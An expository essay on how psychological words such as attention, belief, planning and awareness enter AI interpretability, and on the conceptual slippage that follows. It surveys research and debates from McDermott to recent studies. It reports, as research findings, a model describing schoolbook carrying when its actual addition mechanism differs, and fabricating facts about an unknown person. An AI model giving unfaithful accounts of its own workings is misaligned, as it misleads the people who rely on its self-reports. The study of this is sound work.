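# Psychological terms in AI interpretability and the risk of conceptual slippage

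## How psychological words enter descriptions of AI models

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained model gets from its input to its output, mainly by examining the numbers the model computes. Much of its vocabulary comes from psychology. Researchers write that a model attends to a word, believes a statement, plans a rhyme or introspects, and most of these words have a technical meaning far narrower than the everyday one. Readers who keep to the technical meaning are usually not misled. Conceptual slippage happens when someone takes a technical result and draws a conclusion that only the everyday or psychological sense of the word would support. The mistake can have serious consequences, because the conclusion may be about whether to trust a model's account of itself or whether the model is conscious.

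### The inside of a language model

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, which looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands of them) for each token in the text and then changes these vectors in a series of layers.

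Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can take up something from the vector for "carrot" a few words earlier. The feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position without regard to the others. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the arithmetic. Write x for the vectors that enter a layer, A for the attention block and F for the feed-forward block. Leaving out a normalizing step, the layer computes

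x′ = x + A(x), and then x″ = x′ + F(x′).

Both blocks add to the vector, so at any depth it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the blocks have added so far. This is why researchers can ask how much one component contributed to a prediction.

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside A and F, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a particular input, so they differ from text to text. A "neuron" in this literature is a unit in the middle of the feed-forward block, and its activation is a single number. Zhang and colleagues explain that a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts because networks represent more features than they have neurons, giving each feature its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. A direction is a fixed pattern across many activations, and many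 of the claims that use psychological terms are about directions.

### Reading, steering and labelling

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations contain information about flattery. The researcher collects activations from a few thousand replies, half of them flattering and half not, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. In the simplest case, the probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds the products, and labels the reply "flattering" when the sum passes a threshold. The coefficients define a direction. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) mentions work of this kind on directions for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). An accurate probe shows that a simple classifier can detect the property from the activations,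 but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

Steering tests whether a model uses a representation. Researchers add a chosen vector to the model's activations, or subtract it, and observe how the output changes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company's model Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Claude's second line ended in "rabbit", and the researchers found activations that represented "rabbit" before that line had begun. These early activations influenced how the line ended. When the researchers subtracted the "rabbit" part, Claude produced a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" at the same point, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

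Researchers then have to name what they find. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts it should find, so they have to name each direction by examining the inputs that activate it. Anthropic reports a feature that its researchers labelled "known entities". It becomes active when a question concerns, for example, the basketball player Michael Jordan, and it inhibits a circuit that otherwise makes Claude decline to answer. For "Michael Batkin", a name Claude had no information about, the circuit stayed on and Claude declined. When the researchers manually activated the "known answer" features, Claude stated, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

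*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* describes several newer methods in which a second model turns activations into sentences. With these methods, a psychological word may come from the second model, which learned its vocabulary from human writing.

### Where the words come in

A model's designers can give a component a psychological name before anyone has trained the model, as with "attention". Such a name records a design idea, so it is not evidence of what the component does after training. Researchers who later analyse the components add words of their own. Even the mathematical part of the survey by Zhang and colleagues describes attention heads that "read" and "write", and feed-forward blocks that researchers often treat as "memories".

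A researcher who labels a direction has better grounds for the name than the architect, because the label follows a measurement, but that measurement depends on the examples used. A direction labelled "evil" is, strictly, whatever separated the texts the researcher put in one group from the texts in the other. If the first group was also ruder or more theatrical, the direction may partly track rudeness or theatricality, and readers can't tell this from the label.

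Readers also introduce psychological words when they interpret what a model outputs about itself. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude's answer described the school method of carrying the 1. Inside the model, however, the researchers had found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that determined its last digit. The answer was not a faithful explanation, meaning that it did not report what had produced the output. Anthropic commented that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its own strategies. The researchers established a mismatch between a text and a mechanism, and they suggested a cause that does not involve awareness, which is that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written and learned to do sums separately. "Unaware" may be a fair summary for a general audience, but the experiment did not measure awareness.

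Grammar can also encourage people to see a mind in an AI model. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts ChatGPT in the position of a speaker. They think this probably strengthens the habit, though it may not cause it.

### McDermott's complaint

This practice did not begin with neural networks. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized programs of his day whose parts had names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called wishful mnemonics. He argued that a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and that the researcher is the person most likely to be misled. Mitchell (2021) quotes the passage at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. In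 *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a short commentary that borrows McDermott's title, Paine (2009) writes that the programmer names a thing after what it would be nice for the program to do, then forgets that the program may not do it.

One of McDermott's examples is a semantic network, a diagram of labelled nodes and links that was meant to store knowledge. In it, a node HAPPINESS has a link IS-A to a node STATE-OF-MIND. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* retells the example and remarks that there is nothing inside the HAPPINESS node. All the apparent content comes from the English word, and McDermott proposed replacing such words with meaningless codes to see how much of the system's appeal survived. An earlier memo, Sussman and McDermott's *Why Conniving is Better than Planning*, objected to the programming language PLANNER partly because its basic commands had powerful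 names but only superficial power.

McDermott's complaint was about the burden of proof, not about whether machines can understand. To name a loop UNDERSTAND is to claim that it understands, and readers can then accept the claim as though somebody had already defended it. He did not think AI was unusual in this respect, and ended by saying that people in other fields would turn out to have equally bad faults.

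In 1976 a sceptic could read the code of UNDERSTAND and see what it did. The "known entities" feature came out of training, and researchers found it afterwards. Its label is better founded in that a measurement supports it, but it is harder to check because there is no readable code to compare it with.

### Three misuses of language

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), writing from within machine learning, give a more systematic account in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They sort the field's misuses of language into suggestive definitions, overloaded technical terms and suitcase words, and acknowledge that they have misused language themselves.

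In "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship", Lipton and Steinhardt describe suggestive definitions, which coin technical terms whose colloquial meanings carry connotations that no one has argued for. Their examples include techniques named "curiosity" and "fear", and model components named "thought vectors" and the "consciousness prior". They do not want to eliminate all such language, since it can point to a useful source of inspiration. But they worry that once a term becomes standard, every later author must either use it and pass on the connotation, or replace it and confuse readers who know the old name.

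Overloading means stretching a term that already has an exact technical meaning. "Deconvolution" originally meant the reversal of a convolution, a standard operation in signal processing. One paper on neural networks used the word correctly, but others applied it to any network containing a certain kind of upsampling step, so readers can no longer be sure which sense is meant. This example involves no psychology, which suggests that borrowed words can cause confusion even when nobody is tempted to see minds in machines, and that psychologists' technical terms can be stretched in the same way as engineers'.

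The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky coined the term "suitcase word" for a word into which people have packed several different meanings. His list includes consciousness, thinking, emotion, feeling and attention. Lipton and Steinhardt add some from machine learning, such as "generalization". It can mean doing well on new examples from the same source as the training data, or doing well in a different setting, and a reader who confuses the two will overrate the system. Psychological words were already ambiguous before engineers used them, so someone who asks whether a model has attention "in the human sense" has to say which human sense they mean.

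Lipton and Steinhardt observe that "reading comprehension", once a grand challenge for AI, had come to mean accurate predictions on particular datasets. They cite an analysis of one such test, built from news passages, which found that 73% of the questions could be answered from a single sentence and only 2% required several. Mitchell extended McDermott's complaint to the names of these tests. By then machines had outscored people on several of them, and the press announced that "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". The scores were real, but the claim about reading relied on what the tests were called.

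### The structure of conceptual slippage

People take the same step as the headline writer with other psychological words. An ordinary psychological concept supports many inferences. People who hear that a dog is afraid of something may infer that it will avoid the thing, that its heart is beating faster, that it will be wary of similar things it has never met, and that it feels bad and somebody should help. The technical term of the same name has an operational definition, which specifies the measurement or test that decides whether the term applies. Slippage occurs when someone applies one of the ordinary concept's inferences to a model although the test didn't check it.

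A hypothetical delivery robot chooses among routes by scoring each one. Its programmer adds a component named FEAR, which keeps a list of places where the robot has crashed. If a route passes within two metres of such a place, FEAR lowers its score by 10 × (1 − d/2), where d is the distance in metres. A corridor with a score of 8 runs half a metre from the site of an old collision. FEAR subtracts 7.5, leaving 0.5, so the robot takes a detour that scores 3.

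"FEAR made the robot avoid the corridor" is correct, and so is the prediction that it will avoid the corridor tomorrow. But the owner then reasons that a robot with a fear of accidents will be careful at the top of the stairs, and removes the stair gate. The robot has never fallen down these stairs, so no entry on the list lies within two metres, FEAR subtracts nothing, and the robot falls. A frightened animal would probably have hesitated at an unfamiliar drop, and the owner wrongly applied that expectation to a robot whose FEAR is only a subtraction. A visitor who worries that the robot suffers in the corridor has made the same kind of inference from something else we associate with fear.

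The conclusion may be true even though the grounds for it are faulty. If the robot had also had a separate sensor for drops, it would have stopped at the stairs, and the owner would have been right by luck.

The name of the "known entities" feature can mislead, because we would reasonably expect someone who knows who a person is to be able to tell us something about them. Anthropic found that the feature can activate when Claude recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. The feature then suppresses Claude's default refusal, and Claude makes up an answer. A safety team that took the feature's activation to mean that an answer rests on knowledge would miss these made-up answers, which are the ones it most needs to catch.

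Conceptual slippage doesn't require bad faith, because it is an error of inference that a reader can make even when a paper is carefully written. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) describe a related practice they call glosslighting, which means using a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, benefiting from its everyday associations, and retreating to the narrow sense when someone objects. They discuss the paper that popularized "chain of thought", a method in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper's title includes the phrase "Elicits Reasoning", although its text leaves open whether the network is really reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues focus on what speakers and institutions gain from such ambiguity, whether or not anyone intends it.

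### Three separate questions

Arguments about psychological words in AI tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the word fits, whether the system has the property it names, and whether the claimed consequences follow. Freire and colleagues make a similar distinction between a system's observable performance and claims about its underlying capacities, and insist that these stronger claims be examined one capacity at a time.

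How well a psychological term suits a property of a model depends on how many of the word's ordinary implications its technical sense preserves, and on who will read it. Experiments can inform that judgement but don't settle it. Once the term has an operational definition, experiments can test whether the model has the property, whatever it is called. For example, "FEAR lowers the score near past crashes" can be true even if FEAR is a poor name. Each of the word's other implications needs its own evidence, since a test that supports one may have no bearing on another.

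Whether a psychological term is apt can be a separate question from whether a model meets the criteria given for it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a model's description of its internal state as "introspective awareness" only if the description is accurate, could not have been inferred from the model's own earlier outputs, and follows some internal recognition of the state. If researchers stimulate neurons that drive a model to output "love" and the model says "I am thinking about love", that answer does not qualify just because it is true. LaCroix and colleagues quote the opening of this definition without the criteria, and cite it as a case of defining one mental notion by another. Their doubt about the name may still be reasonable, but someone who shares it can call the result something else and still ask whether a given model meets the criteria.

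In the rhyming experiment, "planning" seems a fairly apt word for an early representation of the final word that shapes the words leading up to it. This effect is well supported for the couplet, because the line changed when the researchers changed the representation, though Anthropic cautions that its methods capture only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts. Anthropic also takes the result as powerful evidence that models "may think on much longer horizons" than the next word. That seems right for a line of verse. But when people talk about planning, they also have in mind holding on to a goal through a week of work, or concealing one, and researchers would have to study models doing that kind of work to find out whether they do either.

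## The case for and against borrowing the words

Researchers can often describe what they find inside a model with either a psychological word or a clumsier technical phrase. Critics argue that psychological words mislead readers and sometimes researchers. Defenders reply that these words can help people predict what a system will do, and that avoiding them can hide real abilities.

### Loans between AI and brain science

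Researchers in a new science need terms faster than they can invent them, so they borrow from neighbouring fields. Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, argue that a borrowed term keeps its old associations. Once people speak of machine learning, it seems natural to ask whether machines learn as animals do, and to look for similarities. Their list of AI's borrowed words includes memory, neuron, synapse and stimulus. They think the two scientific senses of "attention" are so different that they may be separate words with the same spelling.

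Brain scientists have also borrowed words from computing. Ulric Neisser's 1967 book *Cognitive Psychology* compared the psychologist's task to working out how a computer had been programmed, and researchers now describe brains as encoding, filtering and transmitting information. Floridi and Nobre grant that this borrowing has been highly successful, though they think it also reduces minds to calculating machines. Borrowing in both directions complicates comparisons between brains and models. If a neuroscientist writes that a brain region encodes a memory, and an engineer writes that a layer of a network stores one, the region and the layer seem similar, but some of that similarity may exist only because each field took the other's words.

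Floridi and Nobre don't propose a reform, because they think nobody can redirect a language by decree. They hope that meanings will adjust by themselves, as the meaning of "horsepower" did. James Watt defined one horsepower as 550 foot-pounds of work per second so that he could compare steam engines with horses, and nobody now infers from the word that engines resemble horses. But the analogy is less reassuring than they suggest, because people disagree about whether language models have beliefs and have no agreed way to measure belief. Horsepower raised neither problem, since nobody disputed whether an engine was a horse and buyers could check the unit by measurement.

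Neutral words have drawbacks too, as the history of the name "artificial intelligence" shows. John McCarthy, who coined it, recalled in 1973 that he and Claude Shannon had once collected papers under the cautious title "Automata Studies". The papers they received were about automata, and very few had anything to do with McCarthy's goal. For a 1956 summer study he chose "artificial intelligence", so as not to "fly any false flags anymore". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's group tried "complex information processing", which McCarthy thought too neutral to identify a field, since everyone considers their own information complex.

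### Standards from the study of animals

Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, object to only some of the borrowed terms. They accept "memory" and "reinforcement", which have well-established computing senses, and "learning", which is broad enough to cover machines. They worry about what they call rich psychological concepts, such as awareness, perception, agency and theory of mind. Cognitive scientists have argued for decades about whether these concepts apply even to other animals.

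Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as goals and beliefs, to others. In 1978 the psychologists Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have it. One test is a false-belief task, in which an agent sees a reward go into one container, and somebody moves the reward to another while the agent is away. The subject passes by expecting the agent to look in the original container. However, a subject could pass without any notion of belief by following the rule that agents go to the container that received the reward while they were present.

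Psychologists therefore designed experience-projection tasks. In one, a chimpanzee learns from its own experience that one of two similar-looking barriers is see-through and the other opaque. Researchers then test whether it expects a competitor to see through only the see-through one. The chimpanzee hasn't watched others behave around these barriers, so it can't rely on a rule learned from their behaviour. Shevlin and Halina report that after forty years of such work, a consensus was beginning to emerge that chimpanzees attribute some mental states to others, although some researchers still disagreed.

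In 2018 Rabinowitz and colleagues presented ToMnet, a network trained on the behaviour of simple agents moving around a grid. It passed a false-belief task. Shevlin and Halina write that psychologists would say ToMnet reads behaviour rather than attributing mental states, and they consider the result more interesting for that reason. Psychologists had suspected that a subject could pass such tests by reading behaviour alone, but they couldn't show this in animals because they don't know an animal's full learning history.

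AI researchers might reply that they can look inside their systems and so don't need indirect behavioural tests. Shevlin and Halina answer that networks are hard to interpret, and that nobody has settled how theory of mind is structured internally, even in adult humans. Interpretability research has advanced since 2019, which weakens the first answer but not the second. A researcher could trace every step of a circuit and still have no agreed description of the human process to compare it with.

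Shevlin and Halina also point out that rich terms can carry moral weight. If a paper calls a system an intrinsically motivated agent, readers may infer that it has desires, or even some moral responsibility. In 2019 they could write that few people working in AI would literally attribute beliefs or feelings to machines. By 2025 some researchers were testing models for preferences and for states of pleasure and pain (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, *Deflating Deflationism*, 2025). This change has made it harder for readers to know whether an author means such a word literally.

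### How common the words are

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often research abstracts describe AI systems as though they were people. They used AnthroScore, a measure that relies on a language model called RoBERTa. RoBERTa receives a sentence in which a blank replaces a phrase such as "the model", and it computes how probable different words are in the gap. The score is

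A = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ].

Suppose the sentence is "The model understands the question", and that RoBERTa gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 6% and "it" a probability of 3%. The score is then log 2, or about 0.69. A score above zero means a human pronoun fits better than "it". Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero.

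In 158,847 computer science abstracts, the share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among abstracts that mention language models, it rose from over 40% to 48%. These levels are uncertain because the axis on the paper's chart stops at 30%, but the text and the chart agree that the share rose. In an archive of computational linguistics papers, it grew from 5% to 11% between 2007 and 2022. Interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems were the three topics with the highest rates.

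The percentages are easy to overinterpret. If each sentence about a model had an independent 5% chance of scoring above zero, an abstract with eight such sentences would count as anthropomorphic 34% of the time. The score also reflects how a sentence reads, which may differ from what its author believes. The verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences include "understand" and "hallucinate", but also "train" and "prompt", which usually describe what researchers do to a model. The percentages therefore show that sentences that make models sound like people are common and becoming more so, but not how many of them mislead anyone.

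Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned with assumptions that they think lie behind the language. They identify five and suggest alternatives to each.

| Area of research | Assumption | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Human-like methods work best for models | Processing text as raw bytes; reasoning in activations instead of words |
| Alignment | To be safe and helpful, models should reason about human values | Detailed specifications for each role; engineering methods that keep outputs within bounds |
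| Evaluation | Researchers should measure capabilities in human-like ways | Tests designed around weaknesses specific to models; tests of real use |
| Understanding behaviour | Human-like behaviour calls for human-like intentions and moral judgements | Treating outputs as role-play; examining the training data |
| User interaction | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Structured inputs and guided steps |

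The argument seems strongest for interpreting behaviour. Researchers who say that a model intended to deceive may look for a deceitful trait, whereas those who regard the output as role-play have more reason to examine the prompt and the training data. The argument is weaker for training. Ibrahim and Cheng say that today's tokens reflect human intuitions about meaningful units, but a model may receive "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry". Grzankowski and colleagues use this example to explain why models have miscounted the word's letters.

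Counting the words doesn't show that they caused the assumptions. Ibrahim and Cheng credit anthropomorphic thinking with advances such as chain-of-thought prompting, and want researchers to pursue non-anthropomorphic approaches as well.

### What readers take from the words

*Mindful Explanations* (Hindennach, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested how mental verbs affect readers. The researchers first examined 3,533 papers on explainable AI, which tries to make AI decisions understandable to people. Some mental verbs, such as "learn" and "predict", had settled technical senses. Others seemed to attribute awareness ("the model considers") or agency ("the model made a decision"), and the researchers used these in their experiment.

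Participants read a story in which an AI model manages a company's potato fields. The model uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater, and many people fall ill. One group read that the model "can make decisions" and that it "considers" the pollution. A second group read that the model performs calculations on agricultural data, and that information about the pollution influences its output. A third group read no explanation. Two other groups read versions from an earlier experiment about a robot named Jarvis. The researchers recruited 303 people through Amazon's crowdworking site and around their university, and kept 199 after checks for attention and completeness, or about forty per group.

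Participants rated the system's awareness and responsibility from 1 to 7. Hindennach and colleagues analysed the ratings with a model that assumes a continuous scale behind the seven answers. On that scale, participants who read the mental verbs rated the system's awareness 0.84 standard deviations higher than those who had no explanation (95% interval 0.41 to 1.28). For the technical explanation, the difference was 0.23 (−0.20 to 0.67).

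Responsibility ratings showed no clear difference at first. The researchers then told participants that the AI experts who built the system knew about the side effects, and asked them to rate the experts and then the system again. Participants who had read no explanation lowered their rating of the system by 0.43, while those who had read the mental verbs barely changed theirs. Hindennach and colleagues conclude that mental verbs can conceal the responsibility of the people behind a system. However, the two groups' changes differed by 0.46, with an interval from −0.17 to 1.08, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

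The effect on awareness is much clearer, but it may not show that readers made a mistake. The story was all they knew about this fictional model. If the narrator says the model "considers" the pollution, a reader who concludes that it was aware of the pollution may just be believing the narrator. Someone reading a research paper would usually have other evidence, such as a description of the method.

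The experiment also doesn't show how mental verbs affect researchers. Hindennach and colleagues think that authors and readers of technical papers probably recognize the non-literal meaning from context, and they leave the question of whether these authors see AI systems as having minds for future work. A different experiment would have to test whether researchers who write "considers" go on to draw worse conclusions about their own models.

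Other experiments suggest that wording affects what people believe about an AI system more reliably than whether they trust it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and Kim (2025) showed 470 participants either no video or a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models, and a second study with 604 participants replicated this. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictional products, one described in human-like terms and the other not. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the product with the human-like description.

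The effect of psychological wording may depend on which capacity it suggests. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice, while those who attributed more emotion to it were slightly less likely to. The study didn't establish that the attributions caused these differences.

### Words that predict behaviour

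The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of psychological words for machines. He distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we rely on what the system is built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and work out what such an agent would do. Freire and colleagues recount his example of a chess program. Saying that the program "wants" to protect its queen is often a more practical way to predict its next move than describing its code or circuits.

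On this view, a psychological word is justified when it helps us predict behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether "belief" meets this standard. They used three kinds of problem: deciding whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and judging which way the result of a social science experiment went. They gave a model 500 cases of each kind and asked it 16 questions about each case. Three were about how likely something was, and the other 13 required a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

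If the model acts on a belief, one number z between 0 and 1, its degree of belief, should account for all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula was

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z),

where logit(p) means log(p/(1 − p)), and each question has its own α and a positive β. Suppose that β is 2 and α is 2.2 for the question of whether to test a patient. A model whose degree of belief in the disease is 0.25 would then say yes about half the time, and one whose degree of belief is 0.5 would say yes about 90% of the time.

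For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. They also remained accurate for these models when the researchers used a framing of the decision that they hadn't used to fit the formula. The predictions were considerably less accurate for weaker models, whose answers often depended on the framing. For example, many needed a higher degree of belief to say yes when the question described a bet. By Dennett's standard, then, "belief" can be a useful word for one model and a poor one for a less capable model of similar design.

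Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models have beliefs. The disagreement is partly about what the intentional stance is. Freire and colleagues read it as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a stronger version, in which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief lets us predict its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder have shown that "belief" is a useful shorthand for some models. This counts as evidence that those models have beliefs, at least in one-off decisions like these, only if we accept the stronger version.

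It may also be more accurate to attribute a belief to a model together with the text it is working from than to the model alone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that changing the context easily changes a language model's beliefs, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case before giving a probability. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which line of reasoning the model had produced.

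### Whether the words can be literally true

Some philosophers think that successful prediction could never be enough to justify using psychological words. The neuroscientist Bennett and the philosopher Hacker argued in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) that we apply words like "believe" and "decide" based on what a whole person or animal does. In their view, a neuroscientist who writes that the brain decides is applying to a part a word that makes sense only for the whole. They call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes. They think such a sentence is meaningless, not just false, so no experiment could support it.

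Their argument applies most directly to claims about components, such as the claim that part of a network "looks for" a name. Its implications for a whole chatbot are less clear. A chatbot's conversation resembles some of the behaviour they have in mind, but they would ask whether it behaves enough like a living creature. If they are right, researchers can't discover a belief by examining activations alone, any more than neuroscientists could by examining neurons alone.

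In *Pieces of Mind*, Figdor (2018) argues that when biologists use psychological words for other species, or for neurons, they can mean them literally. Some of her best examples involve mathematical models that apply across species. In the drift-diffusion model of decision-making, a subject accumulates noisy evidence about two options and chooses when the evidence reaches a boundary. Scientists have fitted this model to the choices of both people and fruit flies. Figdor concludes that "decide" can refer to the same kind of process in both, and that there is no special reason to treat the human case as the standard.

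But the equations also describe a particle drifting in a fluid, which doesn't decide anything, so a good fit must come with some reason to regard the process as a decision. Even so, Figdor's standard is fairly demanding for AI research. A researcher who followed it would take a model that psychologists had tested on people or animals and check whether it also fitted the network. Researchers usually have less evidence than that when they label directions.

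### Refusing the words too quickly

Critics of anthropomorphism warn against seeing human abilities where there are none. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe the opposite mistake, denying that a model has an ability because it fails a task or succeeds at it in an unfamiliar way. They distinguish performance (how well a system does on a task) from competence (what it could compute under ideal conditions). A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a nervous student may be competent but perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf think AI researchers often recognize that a model can perform well without competence but forget that a competent model can perform badly.

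One of Millière and Rathkopf's examples concerns grammar. Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether models could tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". The models often did worse when asked which sentence was better than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. Answering the question also required judging grammar explicitly, which had little to do with the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf call it auxiliary oversight to conclude from such a failure that the model lacks the ability being tested.

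Taken too far, this defence would make it impossible to show that a model lacks an ability, because one can nearly always find an excuse for a failure. Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions that help prevent this. The extra demand must be conceptually independent of the ability in question, and it must worsen performance. Researchers can check the second condition by removing the demand, as Hu and Frank did. If the model still fails, the demand does not excuse the failure.

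Millière and Rathkopf use the term mechanistic chauvinism for the assumption that a method unlike ours can't amount to real competence. A model that had memorized a table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle new ones, but a model that had learned a general procedure would be, even if no human adds that way. Anthropic found that Claude used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. They don't resemble the method taught in schools, but whether Claude can add depends on how well they work on other sums.

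Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, which researchers can revise as they learn more. This responds to the possible objection that human cognition has to be the standard because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. They add that if the definition of an ability included the physical makeup of a brain, no computer could have that ability, and experiments would be pointless. They also warn of projection in interpretability, since researchers can decode a feature that contributes little to what the network does.

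A more general argument against psychological words is that a language model is "just" predicting the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this rules out a psychological explanation only if the two explanations compete and the one about prediction is better. They needn't compete, since we can explain a person's action by their neurons or by their reasons, and most people accept both. Predicting the next token can also require reasoning, for example when the text is a syllogism missing its last word. And "it predicts the next token" fits anything a language model might write, so it gives us little idea of what a particular model can do.

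Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for consciousness. Language models learn from many descriptions of human experience, which plausibly explains why a model can describe experiences, so we don't have to suppose that it has any. They therefore argue that we may attribute states such as belief and desire to a system if a plausible, undemanding account of those states fits it, but should be much more cautious about attributing consciousness. On one such account, a belief is an internal state that has content and plays the usual causal role of beliefs. They suggest that an author might mark this thinner sense with a qualified term.

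### Evidence for each use

The two sides disagree less in practice than their conclusions suggest. Henry Shevlin wrote the 2019 warning about rich psychological terms with Halina, and he also co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism*. The positions are compatible, since both involve working out what a particular term requires and whether the system meets that requirement. Freire and colleagues, who are sceptical about minds in current AI, accept mental terms as shorthand when their scope is explicit. Millière and Rathkopf quote the philosopher Elliott Sober, who wrote about a similar dispute over animals that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". Bennett and Hacker are the main exception, because they think some such uses of psychological terms make no sense whatever the evidence.

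Some would require separate evidence for each claim made with the same psychological word. ToMnet's success on a false-belief task is evidence that it can predict what an agent with outdated information will do. To claim that it attributes beliefs to the agent, a researcher would need a test that a system relying only on behavioural rules would fail. Neither result would show whether ToMnet has beliefs of its own.

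## What attention and awareness are in people, and how they come apart

Over decades of research, psychologists have found cases in which people pay attention to something without being aware of it. They still disagree about whether people can also be aware of something without paying attention to it. In everyday life the two usually occur together, so it is natural to infer awareness from attention. Someone who reads that a language model attends to a word may therefore conclude that the model is in some way aware of it.

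### How people select information

Each eye sends the brain about a megabyte of raw data per second, more than the brain can process in detail. Attention is the selection of some of this information for further processing, while the rest is processed less. Psychologists often call it selective attention to distinguish it from alertness, which is how awake a person is.

*Attention and consciousness* (Koch and Tsuchiya, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of attention by what drives the selection. Top-down attention follows the person's goals. Someone looking for their keys may select a place (such as the kitchen table), a feature (such as shininess), or a particular object. Stimulus-driven attention follows the properties of the stimulus. A flickering light or a single red dot among green ones briefly attracts attention, whatever the person is trying to do.

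Psychologists often measure attention with a cue. Participants look at the centre of a screen, a flash or an arrow marks one side, and a target then appears on one side or the other. People usually respond faster if the target appears on the marked side, which suggests that their attention had already moved there. They only have to press a key, so researchers can use the same measure with cues and targets that people say they can't see.

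### Disagreement about the word

In *No one knows what attention is*, Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) disagree with the psychologist William James, who wrote in 1890 that "everyone knows what attention is". They argue that psychologists use the word for too many things, including searching for a target, ignoring misleading information, doing two tasks at once and staying ready for something that may happen. They think it highly unlikely that one set of mechanisms is responsible for all of these.

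They also object that psychologists use "attention" both for what they want to explain and for the explanation. Suppose that a woman responds faster to targets on the left after a cue, and a psychologist describes this as attending to the left. Saying that she was faster because she was attending to the left then adds nothing. Britt Anderson had made a similar complaint in *There is no such thing as attention* (2011), that psychologists treat attention as a cause when it is an effect. Anderson's *Stop Paying Attention to Attention* (2021) argues for dropping the term.

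The dispute affects how scientists interpret the brain. Many regard the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the head, as the core of the brain's attention system, but others have found that it also helps to plan movements. Researchers have argued for more than 40 years about whether the region serves attention or intention, according to Hommel and colleagues, who suspect that the brain doesn't separate the two.

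Other psychologists want to keep the word. *Attention as a Unitary Concept* (2020) starts from the ordinary idea that attention is one thing, but concludes that only about half of the term's current meanings can be related to selection. This dispute matters little for individual experiments, since a finding that a cue made people respond faster is clear whatever we call the cause. It matters more for general claims such as "awareness requires attention", which may be true of one kind of attention and false of another.

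### Experience and access

In these experiments, awareness is conscious perception of a stimulus. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes two senses of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, such as what it is like to see red. Information is access conscious when a person can report it, reason with it and act on it. Someone who has just read a word can normally do all three with it. A word flashed too briefly to see may still make a related word easier to recognize, but the person can't repeat the flashed word or think about what it means.

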